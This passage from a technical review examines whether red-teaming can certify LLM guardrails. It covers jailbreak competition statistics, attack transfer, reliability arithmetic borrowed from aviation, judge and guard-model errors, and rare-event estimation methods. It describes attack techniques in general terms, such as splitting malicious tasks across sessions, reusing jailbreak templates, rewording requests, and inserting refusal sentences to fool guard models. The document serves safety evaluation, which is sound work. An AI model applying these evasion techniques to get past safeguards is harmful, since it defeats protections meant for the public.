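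Human attackers did even better. More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in an online competition. On a subset of cases that both the people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while in each case at least one person succeeded. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show how well an average person would do. But a developer who runs only automated attacks can miss weaknesses that the public will find.

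The study is limited evidence about today's commercial systems. The researchers set out to learn whether each defence could fail and did not measure how much effort a real attacker would need. Most of the 12 were also single research defences rather than the layered systems that large companies now use. But the study does establish that a near-zero success rate for old attacks gives almost no information about how well a defence will stop new ones.

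### 1.8 million attempts by the public

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a month-long public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition, which offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. The models acted as agents with tools, such as access to medical records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and participants could appeal to human experts.

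The attackers succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. They succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions. The success rate by target behaviour was 100%, because they repeatedly got every model to commit every kind of violation on the list.

Many of these violations have little to do with refusing harmful requests. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that a user typed to the model directly. Direct attempts to get prohibited content, such as malicious code, are the closest match to an ordinary jailbreak, and they succeeded in 4.8% of sessions.

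The organisers then tested how well attackers could reuse successful attacks. They selected 4,700 and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one try per behaviour, the attacks worked on between 20% and 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, they worked on nearly all behaviours for most models. Once someone has found attacks that work, other people can therefore reuse them with little extra work. The results don't measure how quickly an attacker starting from nothing would succeed, because every attack in the test had already worked on at least one model.

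Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company shared many weaknesses. One prompt template, in which an attacker only has to replace the harmful task, worked for 45% to 58% of behaviours on three of Google's Gemini models. An attacker can therefore develop prompts on a model where failed attempts have no consequences, then use them on a system that might ban him.

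### Whether more capable models are harder to attack

A more capable model may be better both at noticing attempts to trick it and at attacking other models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested both ideas by having language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models wouldn't refuse to help. These models then used four attack methods that imitate human persuasion on the first 50 requests in HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects.

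Better attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers describe the relationship with a curve based on the gap between the two models' scores:

logit(attack success rate) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

The *logit* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked. For the median target, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79, so an attacker exactly as capable as its target should succeed on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 62% on the test and the target scores 85%, the predicted success rate is about 5%. If the scores are swapped, it is about 80%.

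The researchers used this curve to forecast how often human red-teamers will succeed, treating them as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. By this formula, they would succeed less than 1% of the time against a model that scores 99%. If this forecast is right, people will gradually lose the ability to jailbreak new models by persuasion, or to test them that way.

There are good reasons to doubt the forecast. A test of academic knowledge is a crude measure of a person's skill at manipulation, and the attackers' results correlated more strongly with scores on the social science questions than on the science and engineering ones. People also use what they learn from one request in the next, which the tested attacks mostly didn't do. They can also get help from models, and the models that attackers can download keep improving, while a released model's defences may stay the same for months.

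So far, the evidence from human attackers doesn't support the forecast. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used attacks from the public competition and found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. It concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. This is consistent with experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, in which four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their test scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training.

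The two sets of results may be compatible. The curve flattens when the attacker is far more capable than the target, and skilled people may still have had that advantage over the models of early 2025. If so, a model's capability will matter more in future. For now, developers can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

### How long experts need

The increase in attack time from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, described in the institute's December 2025 report, comes from tests of two leading systems on requests about biological misuse. The testers got past the first system's safeguards using a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a new universal jailbreak for the second.

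Once the testers had the jailbreaks, they worked about equally well, so the added safeguards only made the search longer. That delay still helps, because it gives the provider more time to notice the search, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. But the 7 hours is the time it takes to find the jailbreak for the first time. Anyone who gets a copy can use it without searching until the provider blocks it.

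Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. The same report describes basic, widely available jailbreaks that worked on other recent models, and says that jailbreaks are often much easier to find for harmful requests outside biology. Even within a single domain, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Zhu and colleagues found that this attack evaded Anthropic's classifiers almost perfectly and reduced the quality of the model's answers by almost nothing.

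Some criminals don't need such advanced methods. In August 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos reported on prompt logs from attackers' computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Talos found no sophisticated evasion techniques in the logs, only malicious projects split into harmless-looking pieces, and said that guardrails "did not provide much protection".

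## Why passing a red-team test does not certify a guardrail

If a guardrail stops all 3,000 harmful prompts in a developer's test, its failure rate could still be one in 10,000. A guardrail with that failure rate would pass the same test about three times in four.

The formula for repeated attempts gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)^n, and statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

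(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, who may conclude that an operation is safe after performing it many times without a disaster. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out only risks above about 3%.

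The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one such test in 20 would produce no failures. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/n. If the test produces one failure, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per day at that rate, with 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 (one in a thousand) | 3,000 | 2.5 million |
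| 10^−6 (one in a million) | 3 million | 2,500 |
| 10^−9 (one in a billion) | 3 billion | 2.5 |

The volume in the last column comes from *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article about use in mid-2025. Traffic has probably grown since. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at first. However, if only one message in 1,000 is a harmful request, the column's figures shrink by a factor of 1,000.

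Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take more test prompts than ChatGPT received in a day in 2025, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer.

### The precedent from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour of flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing alone could not show that complex software was this reliable.

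They imagined an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing complete ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer can therefore give even odds that the program will last as long again as it already has. To give even odds on another billion hours, he needs to have watched it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. If he can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million, he essentially has to believe, before he starts testing, that the program will last that long.

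Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion from the formula for repeated attempts. A system with a 10^−9 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10^10 hours. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Repairing the faults that testing reveals doesn't solve the problem, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves reliability less. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, raising the average time between failures less than fourfold took almost 12 times as much testing. For another program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the bugs already removed and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 to meet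 the aircraft standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Other evidence can add confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it was also insufficient. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, an observer with no other information should estimate its chance of success on the next at 11/12, or about 92%. Backup programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, just as different companies' models tend to comply with the same harmful requests.

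Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and described two opposite reactions. Some engineers rejected failure probabilities for design faults and wanted better working practices instead. Others used the argument to defend certifying software without them, since nobody could produce them. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between practices still requires judging which will lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a question about probabilities. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

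Another response, proposed in *Design for Validation*, is to design a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. Testing still has a place in standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, though it notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

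Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that work slowly but that engineers can test fast. If a system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. Guardrails have a similar advantage, because developers can run thousands of copies in parallel. Three million trials are expensive but possible. But attackers choose their prompts to make a guardrail fail, unlike the weather an autopilot flies through. The main difficulty for guardrails is that even a very large number of trials without a failure may provide little evidence about how they will handle those prompts.

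### Future prompts, adaptive attackers and changing systems

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for prompts drawn at random from the same source as the test prompts. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software, which can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another because people use it differently. Suppose a guardrail passes a test of 3,000 prompts, which gives a bound of one failure in 1,000. If 1% of the prompts it later receives use a technique missing from the test, and half of those succeed, the actual failure rate is at least one in 200.

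The trials also have to be independent. Many test sets combine a small number of jailbreak templates with a long list of harmful requests. If 3,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and each template works on either nearly everything or nothing, the test amounts to about 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, thirty times what it would be for 3,000 independent trials.

Test results no longer predict how a guardrail will perform in use once an attacker adapts. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the two models stopped almost all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the attacks that succeeded revised their prompts step by step. A tester who used only the fixed disguises would have correctly calculated a very low bound on the success rate of those attacks, but a serious adversary would soon abandon them. Even if attackers don't adapt, the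 mix of prompts can change overnight if someone publishes a jailbreak that works.

The bound also applies to only one version of the system. Developers retrain models, move classifier thresholds and rewrite the instructions that precede each conversation. Most of these changes are meant to improve the guardrail, and small ones probably don't undo everything learned from earlier tests. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that developers become confident in a repair by running the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. A developer who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a million by testing alone needs three million more failure-free trials after every change.

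### When the judge is wrong

Before accepting a report of no side effects, reviewers of medical trials ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* puts this question alongside the number of patients and the length of the study. The same question applies to the judge in a guardrail test, which is responsible for finding harmful responses.

If a judge misses a random 1% of harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials rises only from 3/n to 3.03/n. The error can be much larger if the judge always misses the same kind of answer. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful test prompts, and the judge misses 1% of those answers because of a feature they share. The developer retrains the model until the judge flags nothing. If the retraining removed only the kinds of answers the judge could detect, the model still gives harmful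 answers to 0.1% of the prompts. Three million clean trials would then appear to rule out any failure rate above one in a million, when the true rate is 1,000 times higher. More trials wouldn't reveal these failures, because the judge would miss them too.

Testers also have to test the judge, and the rule of three applies there too. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 1% of harmful answers, they need about 300 answers known to be harmful, and the judge has to catch all of them. To show a miss rate below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. Those answers must also resemble the harmful answers that the guarded model will produce, which is hard to ensure if the model rarely produces any.

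A judge's errors can be both common and systematic. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues studied classifiers known as *guard models* by inserting a sentence of refusal into harmful answers, leaving the harmful content unchanged. When the refusal came at the start, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of a guard called WildGuard from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the harmful answers. Neutral sentences in the same place did so on only 0.7%.

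The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". A model trained on these examples can learn that refusal wording means an answer is safe. Two guards trained on a different dataset were much less affected. They changed their verdicts on about 5% of answers, close to their rates for neutral sentences. Suppressing a small number of internal components also reduced the problem in seven guards, from an average of 16.4% to 3.4%.

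A model that refuses and then helps anyway produces this kind of answer. If a developer uses such a guard as the judge, a test may count some of these answers as successful refusals, and training against the guard's verdicts could make them more common. The guards in the study are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so a large commercial model may well be a better judge. But the five guards whose detection rates the researchers reported in detail caught only 65% to 76% of the harmful answers even without an added refusal, so a miss rate of 1% would be optimistic for them.

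When failures are rare, most of the answers flagged as harmful can be false alarms. A medical article, *The First Positive*, works through a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, every positive result is correct. If it gives one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. If it also misses 10% of real cases, that figure falls only to 4.5%. Similarly, if a model gives one harmful answer in a million and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers will have to read about 10,000 flagged answers for each real failure they find.

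Testers can reduce false alarms by requiring several judges to agree. The Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 study first accepted a success when at least two of three models agreed. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), required at least four of five. Suppose each judge independently catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The stricter rule would cut false alarms from 0.7% to 0.003% but raise misses from about 3% to 8%. The panel in this study also reviewed only apparent successes, so it couldn't catch failures that had been missed before that stage.

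Some disagreements between judges are about what the test should count. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise testers to settle this before they start, particularly for code, where useful and harmful programs can look similar.

### What 1,700 hours without a success can show

The rule of three also works for time. If skilled people attack a guardrail for a total of T hours and find nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate of discovery is about 3/T per hour.

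In tests of a newer version of its classifiers, Anthropic recorded an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming and about 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. With the hours rounded down to 1,700, the upper bound on the discovery rate is one per 570 hours. At that rate, another 20,000 hours of attacks would turn up about 35 universal jailbreaks. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,700 hours without a discovery are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

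The testers did find one lesser vulnerability, a method that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions well enough to count as high-risk. With one discovery, the upper bound on the rate of finding such flaws is about one per 370 hours.

Anthropic reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. That gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. In the public challenge that followed, participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking an updated version, according to HackerOne's *AI Red Teaming Solution Brief*. At the upper bound, that much work would produce between three and four universal jailbreaks. The challenge produced one, plus another that HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* calls "borderline-universal". The two systems were different,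 so the challenge doesn't directly check the earlier result, but even if they had been identical, the successful attacks would have been consistent with it.

These calculations assume that every hour is equally likely to produce a discovery, but a jailbreak takes time to develop. The high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and the only universal jailbreak against one of Anthropic's intermediate designs took 100. If 170 people each try for ten hours, they spend 1,700 hours in total, but no one works for longer than ten. The discovery rate can also rise as attackers share what they have learned, or fall as they run out of ideas.

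The calculations also assume that attackers are equally skilled. Suppose one attacker in 200 could break a system in a day and the rest never could. A test with 50 randomly chosen participants would have a 78% chance of including none of the capable attackers, and giving the participants more time would not help. Anthropic's results include a similar case. In 569,000 attempts on another intermediate design, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all the target questions in similar detail to an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* sensibly describes the final system as having no universal jailbreak "yet discovered".

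A reader who knows this history shouldn't rely on the 1,700 hours alone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that, when an event hasn't happened, analysts should combine the data with everything else they know. It warns that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when used in later calculations. One discovery per 570 hours is therefore a poor best guess, and so is zero, because people eventually broke several similar systems.

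### What red-teaming does establish

A single successful attack, once someone has checked the answer, proves that a guardrail can fail, even if the attacks tested were not a random sample. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty programme 0DIN worked on Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release. Testing stopped early because Anthropic suspended access to the model, so 11 is a minimum.

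Red-teaming can also compare systems if the attacks and the judge stay the same. 0DIN counted 130 known jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. This is strong evidence of progress against known attacks, though Anthropic may have trained the newer models to resist some of them. Oathout and colleagues sent models 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) gave prohibited help 44% of the time, and the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. That gap is too large for any plausible dispute about the judge to reverse the ranking.

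Anthropic found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on its older classifiers and one in 198,000 on the newest, so the discovery rate per attempt fell by almost three-quarters. But even at the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The newer system is probably better, but these counts alone are weak evidence of how much better it is.

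Successful attacks are most directly useful for showing developers what to repair. Red-teamers got past Anthropic's older classifiers by scattering a harmful request through a longer text, or by having the model disguise its answer to look harmless on its own. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the prompt. But outsiders can't count on their findings leading to a repair. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen to FAR.AI, the organisation he leads, but dispute how serious its findings are and don't guarantee that they will act on them.

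When red-teamers find nothing, we learn that a particular group, with particular tools and a certain amount of effort, failed to break one version of the system. This is most informative about attackers who are no more skilled or patient than the testers. If experts fail for 1,700 hours, a provider worried mainly about novices can take considerable comfort, but one worried about a well-funded state programme should take much less, because such a programme could put in that many hours in a week with 50 people.

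## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A refusal test usually records each answer as harmful or harmless. If a model refuses two requests 100 times each, the test scores them the same, even if the chance of a harmful answer is one in 1,000 for one and one in a billion for the other. By the rule of three, 100 refusals rule out only failure rates above about 3%. But a request's chance of getting a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability, follows from the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Testers who can see those token probabilities can use them to learn about the elicitation probability without seeing a harmful answer.

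If a model gives the four tokens of a harmful answer probabilities of 0.001, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn, the chance that it writes exactly this answer is their product, 0.00009, or about one in 11,000. A tester who sampled 100 answers would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it, but could compute its probability exactly by running the model once over the finished text. The model could also give the same help in other words, so this result is only a lower limit on the elicitation probability, the total over all harmful answers, which is harder to estimate.

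### The same request, 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) started with direct sampling, which takes a lot of compute. They gave five open models trained to refuse 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. The requests were plainly worded, without jailbreaks. For each request, the researchers took one answer from each model at temperature zero and then 10,000 random samples at temperature 1. Unlike in Best-of-N, the prompt never changed. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

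| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to five requests at temperature zero, and to about 230 over 10,000 samples. It looked safer than Qwen2.5 with few samples, but less safe with 1,000 samples per request.

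The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, taking 10,000 samples per request will produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests, even for a model that never helps. Olmo's result suggests that this judge makes fewer errors than that. Even if all of Olmo's flagged requests were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge's error rate would be about one in 50,000. The judge could still make more mistakes on other models' refusals. The models are small by current standards and don't reason before they answer, so the percentages may not apply to large commercial models.

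### Sampling from a less safe model

Taking 10,000 samples of every request is too expensive for routine testing, and still far too few to measure a probability of one in a million. *Importance sampling* gets around this by sampling from a different model, called the *proposal*, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the difference. With k answers x₁ to xₖ from the proposal, the estimate is

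(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the tested model writes that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the proposal writes it. A harmful answer that the proposal is 5,000 times as likely as the tested model to write counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful and each has this weight, the estimate is one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the tested model itself would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answer.

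The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can write every answer that the tested model can, but a poor proposal makes the weights vary greatly. If the proposal rarely writes a harmful answer that the tested model is comparatively likely to write, most estimates will miss that answer and be too low, while the few that include it will be far too high. The proposal should therefore be less safe than the tested model but otherwise as similar to it as possible.

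Angell and colleagues made their proposals by partly removing, from each model's activations, a direction associated with refusal. They could also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens of an answer. They used 10% of the requests to choose the best settings for each model. They matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

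This comparison doesn't show how well the method works for much rarer failures. If 10 of 10,000 samples are harmful, the true probability could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%, so the benchmark is uncertain. The researchers also left out requests that drew no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, because they had no benchmark for them. One estimate is 5 × 10^−12, which direct sampling can't check.

The method did less well when Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. With 1,024 samples, its average estimates for Llama 3.1 8B were off by 31% to 129% on requests about disinformation, harassment and illegal goods. Errors of that size matter little for telling a one-in-a-thousand failure from a one-in-a-million failure, but the failures in this test were fairly common, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%.

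Liu and colleagues' own method gave estimates that were off by 14% to 26%, and it doesn't need an unsafe proposal. It has the tested model start many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers, first by the model's activations and later by how harmful the text looks so far. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group keeps its total probability. This puts more of the computation into unusual answers, which are the ones that may turn out harmful.

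Sampling from the tested model also helps if developers later broaden their definition of harm. On a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues set up each method to estimate how often the model wrote very toxic text, then reused the same samples for a looser definition of toxicity. The proposal methods' estimates were about 60% too low because their samples were concentrated on very toxic text. Estimates from the versions of the new method that used activations were within about 2%.

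Another approach is to extrapolate from less safe versions of the model. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B with a copy whose refusal direction had been removed. As they increased the original model's share of the blend, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell roughly in a straight line. They measured the rate for blends where harmful answers were common enough to count, then extended the line to the original model.

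They tested whether the method could pick out, from requests that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100, the ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, and it beat importance sampling. But the test measures only how well a method ranks requests, so a method could do well and still give probabilities that are consistently ten times too low. The straight line was also observed in only one pair of models, without a theory to explain it.

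Besides its use in estimation, a proposal model gives testers hundreds of harmful answers to read. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people need to study rare outputs to predict and control them. However, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even during a test. That concern applies more to agents that can act than to a model whose answers stay on a researcher's computer.

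All of these methods need access to the model's token probabilities or activations. Outside testers therefore can't use them on most commercial models without the developer's help.

### How rewording changes the risk

An estimate that is accurate for one wording of a request can be far off for another. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to make them more effective. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but the elicitation probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%.

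The researchers checked this on 100 requests by directly sampling 100 answers to each original and 100 to its rewording with the highest estimated risk. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. An attacker wouldn't have these estimates but could try 25 wordings.

Developers therefore need to know how elicitation probabilities vary over all the prompts that people might send. Angell and colleagues pooled the 7,725 rewordings, measured 30% of them, and used the results to predict the highest risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

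1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. The researchers split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had some wordings in the measured group and others in the group to predict. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst prompt already measured, because if no measured prompt exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance of exceeding τ is zero for any n.

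Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, earlier studied rare prompts in a much simpler setting. They estimated how often one particular token would be a tiny model's most probable next token on prompts drawn from a fixed distribution. The models had one to four layers, and the probabilities ranged from 10^−9 to 10^−5. One type of method searches for prompts that produce the target token and uses importance sampling to correct for the search. The other fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary prompts and extrapolates from it. Both beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did best.

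A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), reports that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no prompt that works, and so gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Extrapolating from activations avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method, which moves through the space of activations in stages towards the target, was often more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, but the older extrapolation could score better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. An overestimate is probably the less harmful mistake when the failure could kill people.

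### Forecasting the riskiest of 100,000 queries

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* applies extrapolation to large models and realistic requests. The method measures the elicitation probability p of each query in a small evaluation and converts it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural, and the score increases with p. The method then considers only the highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, these follow one of three general patterns under fairly mild conditions. The researchers assumed the pattern known as Gumbel, in which the share S of queries that score above ψ satisfies, for high scores,

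log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the riskiest of n queries:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

This means −log p for the riskiest query follows a power law in the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by the same factor.

Suppose −log p for the riskiest query is 12 among 100 queries and 8 among 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two-thirds, and applying the same factor again gives forecasts of 5.3 for 10,000 queries and 3.6 for 100,000. The riskiest query's elicitation probability would then rise from 0.03% among 1,000 queries to about 2.9%, or about one in 35 tries, among 100,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see only refusals.

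The second logarithm in the score keeps the forecast probability below 100%. If −log p fell in a straight line instead, from 12 to 8 to 4 to 0, the forecast probability would be 100% for 100,000 queries and above 100% for a million.

To test the method, the researchers had a model without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. They then used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability in large sets.

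Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all combinations of sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The other 28% of forecasts must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors may not matter, because some of the probabilities were so small that even a thousandfold error would leave them negligible. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which forecasts were bad.

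The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Most queries are far from failing, so a curve fitted to all of them mainly describes the safe ones.

A specific answer is a crude stand-in for harmful help, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. The researchers therefore also sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how often a keyword suggesting harmful help appeared. Forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. When no query in the evaluation had a 50% chance of producing the keyword but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. These forecasts had the advantage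 of starting from much higher probabilities, because sampling a few hundred answers can't measure low ones. A keyword can also appear in an answer that gives no real help.

The researchers also forecast the chance that the model gives at least one harmful answer when it answers each query once. This combined risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. Forecasts of it from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

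The forecasts could also help red-teamers decide how to allocate their compute. In one experiment, the choice was between many queries from an attacking model that needs little compute and fewer queries from one that needs more. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the one that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

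### Where the forecasts go wrong, and training models to fit them

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically why these forecasts are off. Random variation in the sample usually makes them too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that about one query in 1,000 exceeds, but on average that score is rarer, so the fitted line tends to climb too steeply. The shape of the tail can make the forecast too high or too low, depending on whether the highest scores rise faster or more slowly than a straight line. If the evaluation misses a rare, risky kind of prompt, the forecast will be too low, because the line describes only the other prompts.

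*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the usual error, an overestimate, as the safer one. The current version qualifies this view. The size of the overestimate depends on details such as the shape of the tail, so developers can't rely on it as a safety margin.

On real prompts, the errors went the other way. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Beginning a reply with an offensive word is very different from helping with a weapon, but these prompts are a harder test than queries that one model wrote from one set of instructions.

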